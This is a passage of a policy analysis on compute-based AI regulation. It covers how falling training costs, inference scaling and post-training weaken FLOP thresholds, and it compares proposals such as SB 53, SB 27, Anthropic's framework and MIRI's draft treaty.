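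Small groups do not need to wait that long if someone else publishes the weights. They can then use the capability without training anything, so a training threshold no longer affects them. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year. A model that is half a year behind can still be dangerous. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

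A regulator that uses compute as a filter can still benefit if the largest developers are several months ahead. By watching them, it can learn of a dangerous ability before most people have access to it, and use the time to prepare. Pilz and colleagues suggest controls on laboratory equipment, screening of DNA orders, and using the leaders' stronger models to find software flaws before others can exploit them with weaker models. They warn that defence may not keep up in biology, where even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker one helped design.

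A permanent ban has to keep a dangerous capability from everyone indefinitely, so a lead of a few months helps little. The access effect continues as long as anyone improves chips or training recipes. Leading developers who comply stop training stronger models, so the ban acts like a performance ceiling and lets others catch up. Pilz and colleagues expect a coordinated pause to work only while few developers have access to the dangerous capability. They write that a longer pause might need global coordination and strict oversight of compute, and could still fail.

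If each tenfold fall in cost let ten times as many groups develop a capability, two such falls would raise the number of groups from five to 500. If all 500 attempted a secret training run, inspectors who detect 99% of such runs would still almost certainly miss at least one.

### How many chips a training run needs

Inspectors cannot see operations directly, so they have to look for the chips that perform them. Running at 40% of its peak speed for 90 days, an H100 performs

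10^15 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 = 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

Dividing a threshold by this figure gives the number of chips needed to reach it in 90 days.

| Training compute (FLOP) | H100 chips for 90 days | Rule at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 32,000 | American state thresholds |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | European threshold |
| 10^24 | 320 | Prohibition in MIRI's proposal |
| 10^22 | 3 | Approval in MIRI's proposal |

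At 700 watts each, the chips alone in a cluster of 32,000 H100s draw about 22 megawatts. Such a cluster needs a large building, a strong grid connection and a very large purchase of chips, all of which leave records. A cluster of 320 draws a hundredth as much power and is much harder to notice. Training runs just above 10^22 FLOP could be done on a handful of chips, so states could not verify that part of MIRI's proposal by watching large data centres. They would have to keep track of almost every advanced AI chip.

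Each new generation of chips also reduces the number needed for a given training run. Heim and Koessler give the example of the older A100, which peaks at 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At the same 40% utilization, reaching 10^25 FLOP in 90 days would take about 10,300 A100s but only 3,200 H100s. A rule that defines a large cluster by its number of chips therefore becomes outdated even if training methods never improve.

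Barnett's *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, considers an agreement under which states prohibit training runs above a size limit, move all sizeable clusters into monitored data centres, track new chips and restrict research that would make the limit ineffective. The limit works only if training an advanced model requires a large, monitored cluster and the models that developers can train below the limit are not dangerous.

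As training becomes more efficient, governments can lower the compute limit, but this stops working once a dangerous training run fits on clusters too small to monitor. Barnett expects compute-based governance to become infeasible eventually if efficiency keeps improving, for example when a single consumer chip is enough to train a dangerous model.

A capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would have to need about 32,000 times less compute before it could be trained on one H100 in 90 days. That would take roughly 4.5 years if the requirement fell tenfold a year and 9.4 years if it fell threefold. The wait would be somewhat longer for consumer chips, which are slower, and shorter if chips get faster. These estimates extrapolate over many years, and methods that only help large runs would stop contributing as runs shrink. Monitoring could fail much earlier, because even 320 chips may be too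 few to find reliably, and at the same rates training would fit on that many in 2 to 4.2 years.

Untracked chips make this worse, and Barnett argues that their absolute number matters more than their share of the total. If the world had ten million H100s and inspectors knew the location of 99% of them, the remaining 100,000 could perform three training runs of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, or about 310 runs of 10^24 FLOP. Tracking is still feasible for now because most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres and a small number of factories make nearly all advanced chips.

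A ban has to prevent dangerous training because controlling a finished model is much harder. Barnett writes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips may run on only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, ordinary training leaves many copies, and nobody knows how to prove to another state that every copy has been deleted.

Barnett also rates how easily governments could undo each development. Governments can recover if someone defeats the monitoring devices on chips, but they would find it difficult to regain control of widely scattered chips and almost impossible to reverse algorithmic progress. This seems right, since governments can trace and collect hardware but cannot make researchers everywhere forget a better method.

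Barnett works at MIRI, which favours a halt, and the ratings are judgements, not measurements. Barnett also gives no date, conceding that nobody knows how many scattered chips would be too many, and takes this uncertainty as a reason to act early. Barnett considers comprehensive monitoring of training less useful for governments that can accept much less certainty, such as those that rely on liability or companies' own reports. The warning therefore applies far more to a ban than to current legal thresholds.

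### What a training count leaves out

A training count would be an incomplete guide to capability even if recipes stopped improving. One gap is inference compute, since many models give better answers when they can use more operations on each one. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb in which each tenfold increase in inference compute is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pretraining. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times the usual inference compute would then perform like one trained with

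10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8 FLOP,

or nearly 10^27. Ord wrote that this "threatens to break this entire approach".

By October 2025, the assessment was milder. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, wrote that inference compute complicates thresholds but does not necessarily require abandoning them. Models with large training runs also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable models will probably still come from large training runs. Current methods also tend to reach a point where more inference does not help.

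Ruiloba Portilla tested the earlier worry on public benchmark results and found diminishing returns in every period studied. At any given inference budget, models with more training compute scored higher. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that cutting training compute by a factor of ten requires about 25 times as much inference compute (1.4 orders of magnitude), which almost exactly matches Ord's rule. However, in the example behind this estimate, the same score takes 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300, which is only about 14 times as many (1.2 orders of magnitude). Inference may therefore be a slightly better substitute for training than the estimate implies.

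How far inference compute can substitute for training compute matters more than the exchange rate between them. The plateau makes a jump from 10^24 to 10^27 unlikely at present, but the number of tokens that models can use productively has generally grown. The data are also thin, rely on outside estimates of training compute, and leave out generating many answers and keeping the best. A plateau in average performance may do little to limit misuse, because someone who cares about only a few tasks can concentrate a very large inference budget on each.

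Developers can also use inference to improve a model by training it on its own best answers. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. It searched through possible moves, trained its network to predict the results of the search, and then searched again with the improved network. The final network played at a professional level even without search. Ord cautions that the method may not work as well for language models. Ruiloba Portilla finds that falling inference costs have made it more practical, but has no direct evidence that developers use it.

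Post-training creates another gap, because equal amounts of compute can have very different effects. In a 2025 article with policy writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI compared GPT-4o with the reasoning model o1, which OpenAI probably built on it. The score on a set of graduate-level science questions rose from 48% to 77%, although the extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. A model that had used 9 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining could receive the same proportion of extra training and end at 9.9 × 10^24, still below the European threshold. (Part of the gain came from longer reasoning at inference.)

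Ord reports that xAI later used about 10^26 FLOP on post-training for Grok 4, roughly as much as on pretraining, without a significant improvement in performance. Counting every operation equally would understate the effect of reasoning training on o1 and overstate its effect on Grok 4. Grok 4 also undermines Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pretraining compute. They based that advice on fine-tuning that usually took about 1% as much compute, but their rule would exclude about half of Grok 4's total.

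Tools add to a model's abilities after training. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's o3 did significantly better with tools than without, and cites Claude Code, which gives Anthropic's model access to databases and other software. Epoch AI argues that if better pretraining recipes were the only problem, regulators could update the threshold from time to time, but that changes in post-training and tools make this insufficient. It still considers compute useful for deciding which models deserve scrutiny.

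A regulator that uses compute only to select models for testing can account for much of the capability users could add after training by giving each model good tools and ample inference compute during the test. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires developers to take inference compute into account. States that verify a ban through training compute have no later test. They would have to set the limit low enough to allow for whatever users could add afterwards, and a lower limit would require inspectors to find smaller clusters.

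## Proposed changes to compute rules and the objections to them

### A lower threshold

The simplest response to cheaper training is to lower the compute threshold. In its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed federal duties for large developers whose models need more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the state thresholds. California may adopt the lower threshold before Congress does. On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would lower SB 53's threshold to 10^25 FLOP, embed evaluators in the companies and strengthen enforcement (Mowshowitz, 2026, *RTFB*).

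Lowering the threshold would be a temporary response to more efficient training. If the compute needed for a capability falls tenfold a year, a tenfold cut in the threshold covers that capability for one more year, or for about two if the fall is threefold. The lower threshold would also have gaps from the start, since DeepSeek-V3 used about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, only a third of the new limit of 10^25.

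David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs is too low. In an October post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that a bill based on Anthropic's ideas would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". In late November he added that rich laboratories can absorb compliance costs more easily than small firms, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

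Rough figures support part of this. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 3,200 H100 chips running for 90 days, or 6.9 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, it costs $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. If computing power per dollar keeps improving by a factor of 1.3 a year, the same run will cost less than $4 million in five years. If outside evaluation costs $2 million, it adds 14% to the cost of the start-up's run today, but only 0.2% to the cost of a $1 billion run.

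Anthropic's framework largely avoids the problem by adding a second condition. Its duties apply only to developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up that trains one $14 million model meets neither test.

The draft bill is less clear. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a two-tier structure with a $500 million revenue test, but anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model above 10^25 FLOP counts as a frontier developer. If the revenue test only separates the upper tier from the lower, as in the state laws, small firms would still have some duties. Rijo could not confirm who wrote the draft. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a later statement in which Anthony Cimino,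 Anthropic's head of federal affairs, describes the draft as a translation of the framework into legislative language.

Sacks also argued that the threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about 100 times below leading models, which EconoTimes puts at roughly 10^27 FLOP. According to Anthropic's disclosure a few days later, most of its 2026 models are less than ten times above the threshold, so the threshold is much closer to the frontier than Sacks assumed.

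The dispute reflects a suspicion that Anthropic wants rules its smaller rivals cannot afford. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already answered that charge in August. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) quotes him as writing that the company tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies". The size test is consistent with that claim, but it also means that a small company that trains a dangerous model above 10^25 FLOP has no duties under the framework, although it would have some under SB 53 if the model's training passed 10^26 FLOP.

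AI safety advocates had their own objections to the draft bill, mainly over unlicensed evaluators and the difficulty of blocking a model (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, though Anthropic has promised to rewrite that part. If the override stayed and Congress chose a compute threshold that cheaper training soon made obsolete, states could no longer fill the gap with their own rules.

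### A threshold that changes every year

A legislature can instead assume that any compute threshold will become outdated and provide for updating it. SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to review the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer every year and recommend whether and how to update them. The first report is due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider federal and international thresholds, whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

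The review answers the part of the argument that depends on the threshold staying fixed. It leaves open which way the number should move. To keep covering one dangerous capability, a threshold that starts at T₀ has to fall with the compute requirement:

T = T₀ / g^t,

where g is the yearly fall and t the number of years. To keep covering only the leading models, it has to follow their training compute, which grows by a factor of k a year:

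T = T₀ × k^t.

Erben and colleagues put past growth at four- to fivefold a year for notable models. With k = 4, the two aims soon lead to very different numbers:

| Years after a start at 10^26 | Fixed capability, g = 3 | Fixed capability, g = 10 | Leading models, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10^25 | 4 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 10^23 | 6.4 × 10^27 |

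The argument for raising the threshold over time is that a fixed one already covers more models every year. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* cites a projection by Epoch AI that the number of notable models above the American threshold will grow from about 30 in 2027 to more than 200 in 2030. Lowering the threshold over time would add many more, most of them less capable than the leading models. But raising it would exempt models that can still help someone build a weapon, merely because stronger models exist.

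SB 53 gives more weight to tracking the frontier, since it requires the Department to keep the definition of a frontier model accurate "so that it applies to foundation models at the frontier". Until recently, that wording would have favoured a higher threshold. Anthropic's disclosure now favours a lower one, because some frontier models appear to fall below 10^26. Both aims may therefore support a lower threshold in this first review, but they will conflict again if leading developers return to much larger training runs. A legislature could then set two thresholds, lowering one over time for simple reports and raising the other for expensive audits.

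The main weakness is that this process is slow. The Department only makes recommendations, and the legislature still has to pass a bill while the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling.

The European Commission can act faster because it can amend the European threshold itself. Anthropic's framework also includes a yearly review by an agency. Such powers shorten the delay but make planning harder for developers, because a threshold could change while a model is in training. A schedule announced in advance would be easier to plan for. For example, the threshold could be cut to a third of its level each year unless the agency decides otherwise. The schedule would be wrong whenever progress was faster or slower than expected, but probably less wrong than a fixed threshold.

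Early choices may be hard to reverse. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape for years how California manages AI risks.

### Defining the developer instead of the model

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed rules that apply to the developer, possibly triggered by a certain yearly amount of spending on compute or AI research. A developer that trains a model with a tenth of the compute previously needed usually spends the savings on more research, so its budget doesn't fall with the cost of one model and the rules would still cover it. The Endowment would keep rules for particular models and uses, but give them less weight.

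A legal test that applies to the developer rather than to each model makes training methods that use less compute much less useful for avoiding the law. It also covers work that a compute count for a single finished model leaves out, such as failed experiments and models that a company uses only internally.

A revenue test misses a laboratory that raises billions from investors before it sells anything, whereas a research spending test covers it. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* suggested using either one as a trigger, with examples of about $100 million in yearly revenue or about $1 billion in research or capital spending. The 2026 framework raised the revenue figure to $500 million and applied the tests only to companies that also cross the compute threshold. This brings back the original problem, because a company with $10 billion in revenue is not covered if all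 its models stay below 10^25 FLOP.

The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, also adds a revenue threshold to its definition of a frontier developer, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. Under the state laws, revenue only determines which frontier developers have the heavier duties.

California's SB 27, which Senator Josh Becker introduced on the same day as AB 1, uses research spending. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, explain that a "very large frontier developer" must have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research over the past 12 months, counting compute and staff pay. It must also have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. (They write for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and advised one of the bill's co-sponsors.)

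The compute threshold affects this test twice, because only research on models above 10^25 FLOP counts towards the $1 billion. A developer that spends $3 billion a year, $2.2 billion of it on models just below the threshold, has only $800 million of countable spending, so it is not covered even if it has also trained a much larger model. Lifland and colleagues worry that companies could arrange their research this way at little cost. Counting all spending on general-purpose AI research would remove most of that opportunity.

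Even a test based only on spending can miss a small developer with a dangerous model, a weakness that Sacks's critics would also have to accept in any exemption for small firms. It also misses more developers as costs fall. If a capability takes a $1 billion research programme today and the cost falls fivefold, the next group can reach it for $200 million without meeting the test. The best reply is that large spenders will probably reach new capabilities first, as Pilz and colleagues argued, so a regulator who watches them gets an early warning. That is enough for a law about frontier development, but not for one meant to cover every developer able to produce a given danger.

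### Measuring what models can do

A capability threshold applies to any model that can do something dangerous, however its developer trained it, so it doesn't need to account for methods that reduce training compute. Anthropic's framework allows for such a threshold later if the compute needed to train dangerous models falls. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly.

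Regulators could set a capability threshold using an index that combines many benchmarks, such as Epoch AI's. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how Anthropic adapted the method to evaluate Claude Mythos Preview, placing internal and public tests on a common scale. The method can estimate a model's score from a subset of the tests, so a regulator could retire a test that had become too easy and keep the scale.

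An index can be useful even if it is imprecise. The best models have gained about 16.6 points a year, so an error of three points would amount to roughly two months of progress. By comparison, a year after lawmakers set a compute threshold, it is out of date by a full year of improvements in training methods, even if it was right at first.

General capability is only a proxy for danger, though. A specialised biology model might score badly on an index of mostly mathematics and programming, while a model with a high score might do poorly on questions about laboratory work. A threshold for biological risk therefore needs its own tests, which are much less mature than the indices. Open Philanthropy, a funder, warned in a call for research proposals that rules based on capabilities need accurate evaluations, and that these were not on track to fill the role expected of them.

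The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that a proposed federal framework relies on measurements and definitions that do not exist, including ones for recursive self-improvement and loss of control. Developing these and training certified assessors would take years, and if Congress displaced state law first, the state rules would end before the federal ones could work.

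A developer also can't know a model's capability score before training it, so it can't tell in advance whether a law based on that score will apply. SB 53's review counts this against a definition. The developer may also benefit from a low score, so it could train the model to avoid certain answers or test it without good tools. A law could instead use compute to choose which models to test and the test results to decide which duties apply. This would solve part of the timing problem, but models below the compute threshold would again go untested.

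Pretraining loss, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both published for their own models, is another candidate. A rule could forbid developers to train a model below a certain loss until they had met certain safety conditions. For this, every developer would have to use the same text and the same unit. Dividing the total loss on a passage by its length in bytes removes the effect of splitting text into tokens differently:

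bits per byte = total loss / (ln 2 × number of bytes).

Two models that each have a total loss of 1,000 on a 4,000-byte passage both score 0.36, however many tokens they use. An evaluator would have to keep the text secret, since a developer could otherwise train on it.

Like a capability test, a loss limit would apply equally to improvements from better training methods and from larger runs. Developers also measure loss throughout training, so they could stop before reaching the limit. The serious objection is that pretraining loss doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning. In Vladimir Ivanov's study of open models, capability rose by 6.9 index points a year at a fixed loss. On that estimate, capability could still rise at about 40% of the frontier's recent pace under a limit that held loss constant. A developer could also train on less of the kinds of text used in the loss test,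 which would worsen its score without removing the abilities it cares about.

Loss is therefore a reasonable metric only when used alongside others. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, welcomes it as one of several metrics for slowing frontier development. A loss limit could miss gains from reinforcement learning, but a capability test would be less likely to miss them too.

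### Limiting the search for better recipes

All these rules respond to a training recipe after someone has found it. SB 27 would also slow the search for new recipes at the largest developers. From April 2027, it would cap the share of a developer's compute that goes into frontier AI research, including training, experiments and AI agents. For a set period after the last change to a frontier model's weights, the developer also could not use the model to automate frontier research, but could still train it, evaluate it, serve it to customers or use it for safety work. The bill does not yet specify the cap or the length of that period.

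The cap would weaken the feedback loop in which AI systems help find the next training recipe. If research progress depends equally on labour and experiment compute, halving only the experiment compute reduces the combined input to √0.5, or 71%, of its former level. SB 27's cap also covers AI agents. If agents do most of the research, halving the compute for both agents and experiments reduces the combined input to 50%.

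However, a cap on the share of compute used for research doesn't limit the absolute amount. A developer that must halve its research share but doubles its total compute every year will return to its old amount of research compute after one year. The cap then delays research by about a year without slowing its later growth. That would still be useful to people who want time for safety work, and Lifland and colleagues call a gain of a year or so quite optimistic. According to Mowshowitz, the pseudonymous commentator Roon has mixed feelings about the bill because of its fractional caps.

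Their main criticism is that models below 10^25 FLOP are exempt from both the cap and the delay. A company could do its research with these smaller models, and they think a new one can probably already beat the older, larger models that would still be available during a delay of several months. Public estimates suggest this claim is too strong for the largest models. If training methods become ten times as efficient each year, they improve by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, in six months, so a new model trained with 10^25 FLOP would match an old one trained with 3.2 × 10^25. One outside guess puts Claude Fable 5.0 at 3 × 10^26 FLOP. At the same rate of improvement, it would take about a year and a half before an exempt model could match it.

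Developers could close the gap faster through distillation, if the rule on delays allows it, or with better recipes than outsiders know of. The exemption for experiments with small models is a mistake in any case, because such experiments produced many of the savings in training compute. Leaving them outside the cap lets a developer keep looking for recipes with as many chips as it likes. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption.

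SB 27 also relies at first on developers' own figures. Developers may choose how to count operations and which chips to assign to which work, and independent verification of their reports starts only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap does. Meanwhile, startups could use the largest developers' newest models for research and pass the results back to them. The limits may also come too late, because Lifland and colleagues' forecasts for an AI system better than human AI researchers all centre on 2027.

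The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, which Aaron Scher and colleagues published in 2025, goes much further. It would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and also control research on algorithms. The research controls could keep the ban enforceable for longer, because secret clusters become hard to find once the compute requirement falls to 10^24 FLOP. If the requirement falls tenfold each year (g = 10), it drops from 10^26 FLOP to that level in two years. At g = 3 the same drop takes 4.2 years, and if the controls lowered g to 1.5, it would take more than 11 years.

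Enforcement is the obvious difficulty. Barnett's catalogue shows that researchers found many important methods with very little compute, so a limit on chips would not stop such research. Even Prime Intellect's two-week automated search of 10,000 runs took only about 14,000 chip-hours, which seven H100s could supply in three months. Governments would have to monitor what researchers work on. This would be harder than restricting uranium enrichment, which governments also discourage, because enrichment requires controlled material, while an idea for a better optimiser can be sent by email.

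However, controls on research can fail more often than a ban on dangerous models and still work, because one researcher who escapes them speeds up progress only slightly. If most companies, universities and journals complied, research on cheaper training methods would lose most of its staff, funding and open exchange of results. The remaining risk is that a well-funded secret programme could keep improving its methods after everyone else had stopped.

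The objection based on freedom of research is harder to answer. Cheaper training also lowers the cost of harmless models, including those for medicine and science, and lets universities do work that only large companies can now afford. Before a study could be published, an official would have to judge what others might do with it. In Patel and Han's experiments, six years of better data saved more compute than six years of better model recipes, so a rule that covered only architectures and optimisers would miss the larger source of savings. A rule that also covered ways of cleaning text would restrict a lot of ordinary computer science. Supporters can defend such restrictions only if they think the danger is extreme and that milder rules will fail.

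The AI Futures Project's Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach to research. Developers would publish their algorithmic advances, and inspectors would monitor only the large clusters. Lifland and colleagues still list both Plan A and the treaty, which they call Plan S, as ways to achieve a durable slowdown.

If training recipes were public, inspectors could work out how many chips a dangerous run needs. Vladimir Nesov's estimate for some Claude models fell by a factor of four after Anthropic's disclosure, and an inspector who made the same error about a secret recipe would look for clusters four times too large. Publication would also reduce any one company's lead and spare researchers most of the censorship that the treaty implies.

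But everyone else could immediately use the same recipes. In the calculation above, Plan A leaves g high, perhaps higher than today because researchers can build on one another's work. Monitoring might then last two years, compared with possibly more than eleven under strict research controls. The plan is therefore safest as a short pause while governments prepare something else. Its inspectors would also need the power to make exceptions, because a published method can't be withdrawn if it turns out to make dangerous training possible with a few hundred chips.

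SB 53's review asks whether people other than the developer can verify a definition, and the same question separates these proposals:

| Proposal | What someone has to know | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 10^25 FLOP | All compute used to train the model, including post-training | Auditors and cloud companies, from chip records |
| Yearly update | How fast the compute requirement falls, and how much compute leading models use | Independent researchers, if developers disclose their totals |
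| Developer test | Revenue, and spending on AI research | Financial auditors, though companies can classify research spending in different ways |
| SB 27's cap and delay | The share of compute used for research, and which models did the research | Independent verifiers of the compute reports from October 2028; the delay also needs internal usage records |
| Capability threshold | What the model can do with good tools and ample inference compute | Government institutes or qualified evaluators with full access |
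| Loss limit | The base model's loss on a secret text | An evaluator that holds the text and can run the base model |
| Draft treaty | The location of chips, and what researchers are working on | Inspectors for the chips; mainly intelligence services and whistleblowers for the research |
| Plan A | The location of all large clusters, and whether developers publish everything they find | Inspectors for the clusters; insiders for unpublished methods |
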